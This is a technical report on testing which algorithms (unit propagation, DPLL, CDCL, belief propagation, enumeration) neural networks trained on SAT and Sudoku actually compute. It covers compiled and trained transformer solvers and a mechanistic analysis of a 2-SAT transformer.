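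Any accurate network will pass a monotonicity test that checks only its final answers, however it computes them, because a variable that must be true given some clauses must still be true when more are added. The test is more informative when applied to intermediate states, or to networks that find only some of the deductions. In local search, an extra clause can change the sequence of flips, so a variable that was true after five flips may now be false at that point. A network that relies on surface statistics may also become less sure of a correct conclusion after receiving a helpful clue, which never happens in unit propagation.

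Bailleux proves that when the clauses are fixed and the input is a set of known literals, unit propagation has the same power as monotone circuits, which are built only from AND and OR gates. Such circuits can be very inefficient. Bessiere, Katsirelos and colleagues used this in *Circuit Complexity and Decompositions of Global Constraints* (2009) to study the all-different constraint, which applies to each row, column and box of a Sudoku. No set of clauses of polynomial size lets unit propagation remove every value that a single all-different constraint rules out. This result is about how the number of clauses grows with the size of the constraint, so it doesn't exclude anything for nine digits. But it means that "unit propagation on some set of clauses" is a restriction that a network trained on much larger grids could violate.

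Failing the test is weaker evidence against constraint propagation in general than against unit propagation. *Half-checking propagators* (2020) points out that many of the rules in working constraint solvers are random or heuristic, and therefore not monotonic. For example, a solver might look for hidden singles only while at least 40 cells are empty. Each of its deductions would be correct, but an extra clue could leave fewer than 40 cells empty and make the solver miss a deduction it would otherwise have made. A trained network could easily contain a similar condition.

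### What the other procedures would leave behind

A network that enumerates assignments should have units that respond to whole assignments, such as "the formula is true when a, b and d are true and the rest are false", followed by a step that checks whether any of these units is active. Palumbo and colleagues' 2-SAT network handles five variables, which have 32 possible assignments. Adding ten variables in clauses unconnected to the rest of the formula would multiply the work of enumeration by 1,024 but would not change the work unit propagation does on the original clauses.

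The implication graph method depends on relations between literals, so if a network uses it, a probe should be able to detect whether ¬e leads to e, even when neither has a value yet. Combining relations can also be faster than unit propagation. A network that represents which literals are one arrow apart can combine those relations to cover two arrows, then four, then eight. Four doublings cover a chain of 16 arrows, which would take unit propagation 16 rounds. So if the number of layers a network needs grows with the logarithm of the chain length, it is probably combining relations rather than passing truth values one step at a time.

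If a network does local search, a probe should find a complete assignment at every step and a count of violated clauses that rises and falls. If many variables seem undecided until late in the computation, the network is unlikely to be doing textbook local search.

Belief propagation is easy to confuse with deduction. Dechter and Mateescu (2012), in *A Simple Insight into Iterative Belief Propagation's Success*, compared it with arc consistency, a deductive procedure that removes a value of a variable when some constraint leaves it no compatible values in the other variables. They proved that belief propagation assigns a belief of exactly zero to the same values that arc consistency removes, and at the same steps. These zeros are always correct and never change back. A probe that reads only which values are impossible would therefore give the same results for both procedures, so telling them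 apart requires reading the beliefs between zero and one.

The two clauses (x ∨ y)(x ∨ ¬y) make x true in every solution and leave y free. They also form a loop, because x and y are connected through both clauses. Let p be the probability that x is true in the message from x to the second clause. When the messages stop changing,

p = (1 + p) / (1 + 2p), so p = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

Combining the messages from both clauses gives a belief in x of (2 + √2)/4, or about 0.85, but the correct value is 1. The belief in y is 0.5, which is correct. Unit propagation doesn't assign x a value, while complete deduction shows that x is true. An internal value close to 0.85 on this input would therefore be hard to explain except as belief propagation, especially if the network also produced the predicted fractions on similar formulas.

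Such errors arise because information travels around the loop, returns to its starting point and is counted again, a problem that *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2024) calls double-counting. In *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (2013) ran the algorithm on four probabilistic networks with many loops. In three of them, the beliefs settled after 9 to 15 iterations on average and were close to the exact values. In the fourth, a medical network with about 600 diseases, nearly all the beliefs kept alternating between two values. These were not SAT problems, but a recurrent network whose readable beliefs alternate in this way on formulas with many loops would be behaving like belief propagation and not like unit propagation, which can't alternate because it never withdraws a deduction.

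DPLL and CDCL withdraw conclusions in a particular pattern. *Fast Set Bounds Propagation Using a BDD-SAT Hybrid* (2014) describes how a modern solver records the clause that forced each literal and uses these records to analyse conflicts. A network that works like DPLL should somehow distinguish guesses from forced literals. After a conflict, the guess and its consequences should disappear together, while everything established before the guess should remain. However, a network could also try both values of a variable in parallel, in separate activations, in which case no guess would visibly be undone.

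A network that works like CDCL should also hold learned clauses, such as (¬c ∨ e) in the worked formula. To test for this clause, a researcher could wait until the network has run into the conflict, return it to a state in which e is unassigned, and check whether c now leads directly to e. If erasing the suspected clause from the activations makes the network repeat the conflict, the network was probably reusing it. Reaching the right answer faster on the second attempt would be weaker evidence, because the network might have stored the value of e itself.

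| Procedure | What should be readable | How it should change | Cost or typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit propagation | Each variable as true, false or open | Literals appear in order of round and never disappear | One round per link in a chain; misses conclusions that need a case distinction |
| Enumeration | Units that respond to whole assignments | No partial conclusions before the final check | 2ⁿ assignments for n variables |
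| Implication graph | Whether one literal leads to another | Known connections grow longer, perhaps doubling at each step | Up to (2n)² pairs of literals; works only for 2-SAT |
| Local search | A complete assignment and a count of violated clauses | Variables flip and the count goes up and down | Cannot prove that no solution exists |
| Belief propagation | A graded belief for each variable | Beliefs settle or oscillate; exact zeros stay | Wrong beliefs on loops |
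| DPLL | True, false or open, and which literals are guesses | A guess and its consequences vanish after a conflict | Can repeat the same conflict in several branches |
| CDCL | The same, plus clauses absent from the input | Guesses vanish but learned clauses stay and force literals later | Needs room for the learned clauses |

### A formula that separates the candidates

Four short clauses are enough to rule out some of these procedures:

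(x ∨ y) (x ∨ ¬y) (¬x ∨ y) (¬x ∨ ¬y)

Each of the four possible assignments violates exactly one clause, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Unit propagation derives nothing because every clause has two unassigned literals. Enumeration rejects the formula after four checks. In the implication graph, x and ¬x both lead to y, and y leads back to both. So x and ¬x are in the same strongly connected component, and the implication-graph method also rejects the formula.

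DPLL guesses that x is true, finds that y would have to be both true and false, and reaches the same conflict when it sets x to false. CDCL learns the clause (¬x) from the first conflict, so it does not have to guess again. Local search moves among the four assignments forever, always with one violated clause. Belief propagation, if it starts from even beliefs and passes messages about one variable at a time, leaves both variables at 0.5 and gives no sign of a problem.

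A network still has to give an answer when unit propagation deduces nothing, and training might have made "unsatisfiable" its default. A matched pair of formulas solves this problem. Replacing the last clause with (¬x ∨ z) makes the formula satisfiable, with all three variables true, but unit propagation still deduces nothing. A network that relies only on unit propagation therefore has no basis for giving the two formulas different answers. The researcher should use many such pairs, with different variable names and with single clauses stretched into chains, because a network might recognise one famous four-clause pattern without having any general method.

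Answering these pairs correctly rules out plain unit propagation, but not a slightly stronger form of deduction. According to *Redundancy in Logic II*, if a 2-SAT formula makes a literal true in every solution, assuming the opposite literal always leads unit propagation to a conflict. This is the failed literal rule from Lynce and Ouaknine's Sudoku experiment. Here, assuming either x or ¬x leads to a conflict.

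Gwynne and Kullmann (2012), in *Generalising unit-refutation completeness and SLUR via nested input resolution*, make this rule level 2 of a hierarchy in which unit propagation is level 1. Level 3 assumes a literal, runs level 2, and rejects the assumption if a conflict appears. Each higher level does the same with the level below it. An unsatisfiable formula's hardness is the lowest level that refutes it. No 2-SAT formula has a hardness above 2, so the separating formula has the maximum hardness for 2-SAT. For general SAT, the levels provide increasingly strong hypotheses, and a researcher can look for the level at which a network begins to fail.

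Some test sets can't separate these levels. In a Horn formula, each clause has at most one literal without a negation, and unit propagation alone detects every contradiction. *Propagation complete encodings of smooth DNNF theories* (2019) discusses a stronger property, propagation completeness, under which unit propagation finds every literal that follows from the formula combined with any further assignments. On formulas with this property, a network that perfectly matched unit propagation would also perfectly match complete deduction.

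### Candidate sets and the strongest sound rule

A trained network may well find most of the deductions that a rule allows, along with a few that the rule doesn't allow. To measure this, researchers can use a scale from abstract interpretation, the theory that also inspired Palumbo and colleagues' axioms. The scale applies to both Sudoku and SAT. A Sudoku state lists every cell's candidate set. In SAT, as *Encoding Linear Constraints into SAT* (2020) explains, an unassigned variable has the candidate set {true, false}, and an assigned variable has only one value left.

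One state is below another if each of its candidate sets is contained in the other's corresponding set. Every value is still possible at the top, and the contradictory states, in which some variable has no candidates left, are at the bottom. These states form a lattice, meaning that any two have a closest common state above them and another below. Deduction moves down the lattice by removing candidates.

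Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, define the strongest possible deduction on this lattice and use it to train a recurrent puzzle solver. Here α and γ connect candidate sets with complete solutions, instead of connecting activations with symbols as they did in Palumbo and colleagues' axioms. The map γ turns a state a into the set of all complete assignments that use only its candidates. The map α goes back, collecting for each variable the values that occur in a set of assignments. The strongest sound operator is then

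ded(a) = α(γ(a) ∩ solutions).

In the worked formula, unit propagation makes a, b and c true. The variables d, e and f still have two candidates each, so γ(a) contains eight assignments. Only two are solutions, and both make e and f true but differ on d. Applying α to these two solutions gives {true, false} for d and {true} for e and f. The operator has removed "e is false" and "f is false" and correctly left d open.

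Even this operator can't express everything that follows from the constraints. If exactly one of x and y must be true, each variable is true in one solution and false in the other, so the operator can't eliminate any candidates. The state doesn't record that x and y must differ, because it lists each variable's candidates separately.

*Synthesizing Abstract Transformers* (2021) credits Cousot and Cousot with proving in 1977 that a most precise sound operator exists under reasonable conditions, but notes that the definition gives no way to compute it. For small test problems, a researcher can compute the operator's result by using a SAT solver to check, for each remaining candidate, whether any solution still uses it. This is even easier in a Sudoku with a unique solution, because every candidate other than the correct digit can be removed, as long as no correct digit has already been removed.

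Combining the strongest operators for separate parts of a problem doesn't necessarily produce the strongest operator for the whole, as *Analyzing the Analyzers* (2026) notes for abstract interpretation in general. The strongest sound operator for a single clause removes a value only when all the other literals are false, and applying it repeatedly to all the clauses is unit propagation. On the separating formula, unit propagation removes nothing, yet the strongest operator for all four clauses together removes every candidate. A network could therefore apply the strongest operator to each clause and still miss what the clauses jointly imply.

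Familiar Sudoku techniques such as naked singles are also sound, but they leave behind some of the candidates that ded would remove.

### Scoring a partial match

Suppose a researcher tests a network on a set of Sudoku states in which ded would remove 200 candidates. The hypothesis is that the network uses naked singles, a rule that removes 120 of the 200. The network removes 150 candidates, of which 118 are among the rule's 120, 30 are correct removals that the rule doesn't make, and 2 are wrong.

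A single percentage would omit most of the information in these counts, so it helps to compare them with the scores that an exact copy of the rule and a complete deducer would get.

| Score | Invented network | Exact copy of the rule | Complete deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule's removals that it also makes | 118/120 = 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Its removals that belong to the rule | 118/150 = 78.7% | 100% | 60% |
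| Agreement: shared removals out of all removals by either | 118/152 = 77.6% | 100% | 60% |
| Soundness: its removals that are correct | 148/150 = 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Completeness: removable candidates that it removes | 148/200 = 74% | 60% | 100% |
| Correct removals beyond the rule | 30/80 = 37.5% | 0% | 100% |

The 98.3 per cent is the least informative figure for testing naked singles, because a complete deducer would score 100 per cent on it, and so would a defective network that removed every candidate on the grid. The 77.6 per cent agreement is a better summary because it also counts removals made only by the network or only by the naked-singles procedure. By that measure, naked singles describe much of the network's behaviour but leave a good deal unexplained.

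Naked singles mostly fail to explain the network's 30 other correct removals. These are 37.5 per cent of the removals that naked singles leave undone, and an exact copy of the rule would make none of them. The natural next step is to add hidden singles to the hypothesis. If hidden singles account for 28 of the 30, and do about as well on new puzzles, the network probably uses both techniques. If no textbook rule accounts for the 30, the network may have learned an irregular mixture of patterns. The two naked singles the network missed matter less, unless they share some feature, such as both being in the last round of a long chain.

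Soundness of 98.7 per cent means that 2 of the 150 removals eliminated a digit the solution needs. A sound rule never does this, however strong it is. One wrong removal can make a puzzle unsolvable, so a small error rate per candidate may mean a large error rate per puzzle. Completeness of 74 per cent means that the network deduces more than the rule, which reaches 60 per cent, but far less than the puzzles allow. Completeness measures deductive strength but gives little evidence about which algorithm the network uses.

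These scores are based on counts of candidates, whereas the match error ε is the fraction of inputs on which the network and the rule disagree. Here they disagree about 34 candidates: 30 extra correct removals, 2 wrong ones and 2 missed ones. If the states came from 20 puzzles, those disagreements could all fall in three puzzles, giving an ε of 0.15, or be spread across all 20, giving an ε of 1. Reporting both the scores and ε shows whether the network departs from the rule on a few inputs or on almost all of them.

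Soundness scores also depend on how the researcher defines a wrong removal. With its standard settings, the solver used by Davis and colleagues removes a candidate when the network's confidence in it falls below 0.1. They report that 1.76 per cent of these removals eliminated the correct digit for networks at an intermediate stage of training. The figure was 0.67 per cent with a threshold of 0.05 and 6.21 per cent with a threshold of 0.5.

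Changing the search had a larger effect on the same trained networks. The solver guesses when deduction stalls, and normally restarts from the original puzzle after a conflict. When Davis and colleagues made it return only to the state before its latest guess, the share of wrong removals rose to 16.67 per cent. This happened because the solver spent more time in states that already contained a wrong guess, where removals also count towards the score, not because the network became worse at deduction.

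After a wrong guess, even perfect logic can eliminate the correct digit. If a solver wrongly guesses a 3 in one cell, naked singles will rightly remove 3 from the rest of the row, including the cell where it belongs in the solution. The operator ded avoids this problem because it considers only solutions compatible with the current state. Here there are none, so any removal is sound. To test whether a network follows a sound rule, researchers should score each removal against the state the network received. The original solution is the right standard for measuring how often the whole system goes wrong.

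## Can a transformer run a SAT solver, and does it learn one from solver traces?

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many rounds of unit propagation it can perform in one forward pass, and complexity theory makes this limit precise.

### What one pass can compute

The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Unit propagation is complete for P, which means that a simple translation turns any problem in P into the question of whether unit propagation forces a given literal. The translation uses circuits of AND and OR gates, which can express any polynomial-time computation if they receive each input together with its negation. An AND gate with inputs x and y and output g becomes the clause (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ g), and an OR gate becomes the two clauses (¬x ∨ g) and (¬y ∨ g). Given a one-literal clause for every true input, unit propagation forces g exactly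 when the gate would output true, though it takes many rounds to work through a deep circuit.

One pass of a transformer falls in a class called TC0, assuming the transformer has a fixed number of layers and the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, when some gates can check whether enough of their inputs are true. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, by Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, cites Merrill and Sabharwal on the limits of a single pass.

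If TC0 is smaller than P, no such transformer can reproduce unit propagation on every formula in one pass. Such a transformer could still carry out any fixed number of rounds of propagation, and it might find shortcuts for simple chains. The limit doesn't apply to formulas of a fixed size, because a large enough network could store all the answers.

Most complexity theorists expect that TC0 is smaller than P, but the question was open for decades. AI systems settled several comparable questions in the autumn of 2026. In a blog post of 25 November, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) reports proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long. No proof that TC0 is smaller than P seems to have appeared by that date, and P ≠ NP would not imply it. The limit on single passes is therefore best treated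 as conditional on TC0 being smaller than P.

Writing out intermediate results removes the limit. According to Pan and colleagues, Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that a transformer can solve any problem in P by writing a polynomial number of tokens. That general construction simulates a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer, and writes at least one token for every step the machine takes.

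### A DPLL solver in seven layers

Pan and colleagues designed a transformer that needs far fewer tokens, because each pass examines every clause at once. They prove that for any limits p and c, there is a network with seven layers and five attention heads per layer that can decide whether any 3-SAT formula with up to p variables and c clauses is satisfiable. The network does this by writing out a DPLL search.

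The network reads formulas in a standard text format, in which 2 stands for the second variable, −2 for its negation and 0 for the end of a clause. With a to f numbered 1 to 6, the worked formula from the first section becomes

1 0 −1 2 0 −2 3 0 −3 4 5 0 −3 −4 5 0 −3 −5 6 0

If the network's first guess is ¬e, it writes the following trace, shown here with the control tokens spelled out as words:

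1 2 3 guess −5 4 backtrack 1 2 3 5 6 SAT

This is the DPLL search from the first section. The guess forces two contradictory literals. The network writes one of them, 4, and the next pass finds a clause whose literals are all false. After the backtrack token, the network copies the assignments that came before the guess, writes the opposite of the guess and continues. It stops with d unassigned because every clause already has a true literal.

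The first four layers locate the ends of clauses, the latest guess and the latest backtrack in this text, and add up the literals between markers to form one vector for each clause and one for the current assignment. The fifth layer performs the logical reasoning. One of its attention heads gives each clause a score of minus the number of its literals that are not false. A dummy position at the start of the text has a fixed score of −0.5. A clause whose literals are all false scores 0, so the head attends to it, which indicates a conflict. If there is no such clause, every clause scores −1 or less and the head attends to the dummy position.

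To find forced literals, another head gives the dummy a score of −1.5, so it attends to all the clauses that score −1. The head and the MLP then do the vector arithmetic described in the third section, which leaves only the new literals. A third head uses a similar method to check whether every clause has a true literal.

The last two layers and the output step choose the next token by using the first rule that applies in a fixed order. If every clause has a true literal, the network writes SAT. If there is a conflict, it writes UNSAT when no guess remains to undo, and otherwise backtracks. If neither rule applies, it copies any old assignments that still need copying, then writes forced literals, and guesses only when there is nothing else to do. Each pass performs one round of propagation and writes one of the results, so a chain of 100 forced literals takes 100 tokens but no more layers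 than a chain of two.

To prove that the construction works, Pan and colleagues define a function that maps the text so far to a DPLL state, which consists of the formula and a list of guessed and forced literals. They argue that the written steps correspond to legal DPLL moves. The function serves as an abstraction map, but it translates text instead of activations.

In the worst case, the trace may need p · 2ᵖ⁺¹ tokens, or about 42 million for 20 variables. This exponential bound comes from the construction's use of DPLL, not from 3-SAT itself. In October 2026, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presented an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that eventually falls below any fixed fraction of the number of variables. This refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no such algorithm exists. Results of this kind may make no practical difference.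 OpenAI announced a separate algorithm the same month, and Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

### Compiling the solver

Pan and colleagues also built the network. Their compiler, PARAT, turns programs of array operations written in a restricted form of Python into the weights of a transformer. The programs cannot contain loops or branches that depend on the data. Checking that a theoretical design works is much easier with the compiler than by writing the weights by hand.

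They compiled a solver for up to 20 variables and 88 clauses and tested it on 51 sets of 2,000 random formulas, with every size from 4 to 20 variables represented. Random 3-SAT formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at about 4.26 clauses per variable. All the test formulas had between 4.1 and 4.4 clauses per variable, so the ratio alone was little help in predicting satisfiability. In a third of the sets, the formulas came in pairs that differed in a single literal, one satisfiable and the other not.

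The compiled solver answered every formula correctly. Its traces for formulas with p variables never exceeded 8p · 2^(0.08p) tokens, or about 485 tokens for 20 variables. Propagation evidently eliminated most of the search.

Ordinary attention always gives some weight to the wrong positions, so the lookups in the fifth layer work only if a scaling factor makes the attention sharp enough. On the paired formulas, the solver made no errors once this factor reached 17.5. At lower values it made errors, and made more of them on formulas with more variables. Larger formulas also need longer vectors, so no single set of weights handles every size, and the construction provides a separate network for each maximum size.

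Like the networks that Tracr compiles, this solver could serve as a test case for the methods in the second section.

### Training on SAT traces

Training will not necessarily find suitable weights, even though they exist. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-style transformers with 6 or 12 layers on formulas followed by solver traces. They generated the formulas in three ways and two size ranges (6 to 10 and 11 to 15 variables), with 500,000 formulas in each training set. They separately scored the final answer and whether every token of the trace was a legal DPLL step, allowing any choice of guesses.

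Within the size range used in training, the models gave the right answer at least 99.1 per cent of the time for every combination of training and test generator, including when the two differed. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that transformers answering in a single pass fail this kind of test, so writing out the steps seems to help a great deal.

The traces were less reliable than the answers. Models trained on formulas with lopsided statistics and tested on the paired formulas with 11 to 15 variables gave the right answer 99.81 per cent of the time, but wrote a fully legal trace only 86.06 per cent of the time. So on about one formula in seven, the model gave the right answer even though its trace had at least one illegal step. Either most of these illegal steps were harmless, or the model does not get its answer from the trace alone.

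Accuracy fell steeply on formulas with more variables than those in training. It seems more likely that the models learned a procedure that depended on the formula sizes in their training data than that the networks were too small. The compiled solver can handle 20 variables with seven layers, and the larger trained model had twelve, so a shortage of layers doesn't seem to explain the drop. Pan and colleagues regard the failure as consistent with their theory, in which larger formulas need larger networks, but the theory gives no particular reason to expect trouble at 16 variables. The longer texts may have contributed. Unfamiliar symbols can't be the reason, because Pan and colleagues shuffled the variable numbers so that the models saw all 20 during training.

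In *Large Language Models in SAT Reasoning*, Hyner, Dušek and colleagues (2026) trained models on traces of CDCL, a more sophisticated algorithm. They recorded 1.2 million traces on formulas with 5 to 15 variables, divided equally between the main search loop, unit propagation and conflict analysis, the procedure that learns a clause. They trained a small 12-layer model on each procedure and a fourth model on all three.

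When a model wrote a command to read the current assignments or clauses, a separate program inserted them into the text, so the model did not have to keep track of the solver's state. The table gives the share of 512 test traces that the models reproduced exactly.

| Procedure | 5–15 variables, own model | 5–15 variables, joint model | 16–25 variables, own model | 16–25 variables, joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
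| Main search loop | 84.4% | 99.6% | 64.1% | 87.7% |
| Unit propagation | 96.3% | 96.9% | 69.7% | 65.0% |
| Conflict analysis | 95.3% | 94.3% | 40.4% | 47.1% |

On larger formulas, accuracy fell most for conflict analysis, the part that distinguishes CDCL from DPLL. Each trace also covers only one call to a procedure, and solving a formula takes many. The smaller formulas needed an average of 11.5 calls to unit propagation, 4.1 to conflict analysis and 8.2 to the main loop. If errors were independent, the joint model would reproduce every call without error for about half of the smaller formulas and almost none of the larger ones, which needed roughly twice as many calls.

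That estimate may be too harsh, because exact matching also penalises harmless differences, and Hyner and colleagues did not measure whether the models' steps were logically valid. Trace length may also have contributed to the drop on larger formulas. Traces for these formulas averaged 3,858 tokens, close to the 4,096 the models could read at once, so some probably did not fit.

### Training on Sudoku traces

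Sudoku grids have a fixed size, so studies of Sudoku avoid the problem of longer inputs but cannot test whether a learned procedure extends to larger puzzles. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 1.8 million puzzles that a solver could finish with seven human strategies and no guessing. The training text listed the row, column and digit of each empty cell in the order the solver filled them.

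A model trained on cells listed from top left to bottom right solved 7.2 per cent of the test puzzles, while one trained on cells listed in the solver's order solved 87.18 per cent. Beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial texts at each step instead of one, raised the second figure to 94.21 per cent. The solver's order helped less on Zebra puzzles, where clues match people to houses and drinks, raising the share solved from 79.36 to 91.17 per cent.

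Most of the remaining Sudoku errors came from choosing a cell that was not ready to fill. The model filled in 94.23 per cent of cells correctly when it chose the order, and 99.02 per cent when the solver chose. The solver's choices did little to help a model trained on cells in random order, which still got only 54.57 per cent right. So the first model apparently learned from the solver's order how to fill cells as well as which to fill first.

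Only two of the seven strategies fill a cell. The other five remove candidates, and these removals never appear in the training text, so the model must work them out within its forward passes. Shah and colleagues therefore tested whether the model tracks candidate sets. For each empty cell, they had it predict a digit and took its k highest-scoring digits, where k was the size of the solver's candidate set. On puzzles that the model solved correctly, the average overlap with the solver's set was 93 per cent with 35 cells filled and 99 per cent with 75.

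They call this probing, but it uses the model's output scores rather than its internal activations. Supplying k also makes the test easier. Late in a puzzle, when many candidate sets contain a single digit, the test does little more than check whether the model predicts the correct digit.

*Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos, 2025) used the same architecture but replaced the five harder strategies with search. In its traces, the solver fills in naked and hidden singles until none are left, then guesses a digit and continues. At a dead end, it returns to the latest guess and tries another digit in the same cell. The trained model solved 98.9 per cent of randomly generated puzzles. Shah and colleagues' model solved 67.16 per cent of a similar collection, which included puzzles that the seven strategies can't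 solve.

In addition to search, Giannoulis and colleagues used one token per move instead of three, and trained the model to accept every valid next move, not just the one in the trace. With the same approach, a transformer solved 99 per cent of random problems in 1-in-3 SAT, where exactly one of the three literals in each clause must be true.

Their second version goes beyond imitation. It makes a single guess, applies singles, and starts again from the original puzzle if they don't finish it. This simpler scheme solved 99.8 per cent of puzzles, so nearly every puzzle has a guess after which singles are enough. Such a guess is called a backdoor. If the model gives probability pᵢ to backdoor i, the expected number of attempts is

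1 / (p₁ + p₂ + …),

and training made this number as small as possible. The median puzzle took 1.5 guesses. An idealised player who knew every digit, but not which cells were backdoors, would have needed 2.3.

DPLL does not specify which guess to make, so even a perfect match with DPLL would not explain this skill. A hypothesis about such a network has to include a rule for choosing guesses, and none of the textbook procedures in this report has a rule that predicts backdoors.

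### What correct steps leave open

A network that writes correct traces goes through the solver's states in the right order, which is much stronger evidence that it has learned the solver than correct answers alone. But the network computes each token in a full forward pass, and the trace does not show what happens during that pass. The compiled solver writes c after counting the non-false literals in each clause. A trained network could write the same c because it matches a pattern of symbols from training, or because it computed the whole solution at the start and is now copying it.

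Traces also make probing less informative. Once the network has written 2, the fact that b is true is part of its input, so finding this fact in the activations proves little. Editing the trace is a better test. Suppose a researcher changes 1 2 to 1 −2 at the start of the worked trace. The clause (¬a ∨ b) is now false and there is no guess to undo, so a network that follows DPLL from the written state should answer UNSAT. A network that works from the formula alone would continue with 3.

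Even this test shows only which parts of the text the network uses. To find out how it computes the next literal from that text, one has to examine the activations within a forward pass, as researchers have done with a transformer trained on Sudoku traces.

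## What does a transformer trained on 2-SAT compute?

In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (2024), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues trained a small transformer to decide whether 2-SAT formulas are satisfiable and then worked out how it does so. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, the 2025 version of the paper, uses this model as its main example and tests the explanation against the four axioms.

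The transformer has two blocks, each with attention followed by an MLP. It outputs its answer without intermediate steps. Every formula has ten clauses and at most five variables. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, so a network that always gave the same answer would be right half the time. The trained network classified 99.76 per cent of the test formulas correctly.

Memorising the formulas can't explain that score. Five variables allow 40 clauses on two different variables, because there are ten pairs of variables and four combinations of signs for each pair. Ignoring order, there are about 850 million ways to choose ten of these clauses, but the five variables have only 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments.

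### A parser and a list of assignments

The first block works as a parser. It combines the two literals of each clause and stores the result at the position of the second literal. This is the earliest position where both literals are available, because each position in this type of transformer can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

The second block evaluates the formula. Its attention gathers the ten stored clauses at the position where the network gives its answer, and its MLP then processes them. Palumbo and colleagues traced the decision to 34 hidden neurons in this MLP, which respond to whether the formula holds under particular assignments. The output is roughly a logical OR of these neurons, so the network answers "satisfiable" if any of them is sufficiently active. Palumbo and colleagues call this stage "approximate brute-force evaluation" in their slides.

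An idealised version shows how one layer of neurons can check every assignment at once. For each assignment v, let one neuron compute

n(v) = max(0, 1 − number of clauses that v violates).

The result is 1 if v satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Adding up all 32 results gives the number of solutions, and the formula is satisfiable if the total is at least 1.

The weights for such a neuron are simple. With variables a to e, TFTFF is the assignment that makes a and c true and the others false. It violates exactly one of the four possible clauses on each pair of variables, such as (¬a ∨ b) on a and b. The neuron therefore needs a penalty for ten of the 40 possible clauses and none for the other 30.

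In the trained network, however, many neurons respond to more than one assignment, and some assignments activate more than one neuron. Palumbo and colleagues described the neurons in two ways. The simpler description treats each neuron as a disjunction, which is active if the formula holds under at least one assignment on a list specific to that neuron. The other gives each neuron a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the formula holds under particular assignments. Unlike a list, a tree can include exceptions.

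There is a mathematical reason to expect exceptions. Suppose a neuron should be active whenever TFTFF or TTTFF satisfies the formula. These assignments differ only in b. The clauses (¬a ∨ b) and (b ∨ ¬c) rule out the first, while (¬a ∨ ¬b) and (¬b ∨ ¬c) rule out the second. The neuron should be active when a formula contains both clauses from the first pair, or both from the second, because those clauses rule out only one assignment. It should be inactive when a formula contains (¬a ∨ b) and (¬a ∨ ¬b), or (b ∨ ¬c) and (¬b ∨ ¬c), because those clauses rule out both.

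A neuron that only adds up one contribution per clause can't compute the disjunction exactly. The two cases where it should be active contain the same four clauses in total as the two cases where it should be off, so both pairs have the same total contribution. At least one of the cases where it should be active must then score no higher than one where it should be off. A neuron with two assignments on its list can therefore only approximate the disjunction, unless the attention or the first block computes part of it.

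### How well the explanation fits

Each match error ε that Palumbo and colleagues report is the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, so the error rates they observed were slightly lower.

To test the parser, the researchers replaced the first block's output with activations constructed from the ten clauses alone, then let the second block run as usual. The final answer changed on at most 4.18 per cent of formulas (ε = 0.0418), so the list of clauses contains nearly everything the second block needs. The changed answers could mean that the second block sometimes uses other information from the first, or that the constructed activations differ slightly from the ones it normally receives.

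The two descriptions of the neurons gave these results:

| Test of the second block | ε with decision trees | ε with disjunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which of the 34 neurons are active | 0.182 | 0.309 |
| Replacing the neurons, with an amplified signal | 0.0128 | 0.0029 |
| Replacing the neurons, without amplification | 0.249 | 0.135 |

The errors in the first row look large partly because the equivalence axioms compare whole states, so one wrong neuron out of 34 causes a mismatch. If errors on different neurons were independent, the figures would correspond to per-neuron error rates of about 0.6 per cent for the trees and 1.1 per cent for the disjunctions.

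However, half of the formulas are unsatisfiable, and on those every disjunction predicts that its neuron will be inactive. If those predictions are correct, nearly all the errors fall on the satisfiable half. The disjunctions would then mispredict at least one neuron on about 60 per cent of satisfiable formulas, and the trees would do so on over a third.

In the replacement tests, the network's answer rarely changed when the signal was amplified. Without amplification, the decision trees changed the answer on up to a quarter of formulas. This is a poor result, because a constant answer would disagree with the network only about half the time.

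Amplification matters because the output is not a true OR, in which one active neuron would always be enough. The last part of the network computes a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, and the answer depends on whether that sum is high enough. A single neuron at its usual strength may fall short, and the trained network probably makes up the difference with stronger activations or with weak responses from other neurons. The replacement removes those variations because it allows each neuron only two values, "active" and "inactive". A larger value for "active" lets one neuron determine the answer, but it also gives the later part of the network a stronger signal than it normally receives.

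If this causes the errors without amplification, most should be satisfiable formulas that the altered network classifies as unsatisfiable. With half the formulas satisfiable, an ε of 0.249 would mean that the network misclassifies about half of the satisfiable ones. Under the disjunctions, it would misclassify about 27 per cent of them.

### Better predictions, worse answers

The decision trees predict the neurons better than the disjunctions do, yet replacing the neurons with the trees' predictions changes the answer about four times as often as using the disjunctions' predictions does. This can happen because a prediction test counts every wrong neuron equally, while a replacement test counts only mistakes that change the final answer. For example, if a formula has three solutions and the predictions miss one of the neurons that should respond, the others can still produce the right answer.

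Missing an assignment is a more serious error. Together, the disjunctions cover all 32 assignments, but no decision tree makes a neuron respond to TFTFF or TTTFT. If one of these is a formula's only solution, the trees predict no active neurons, and the altered network wrongly outputs "unsatisfiable".

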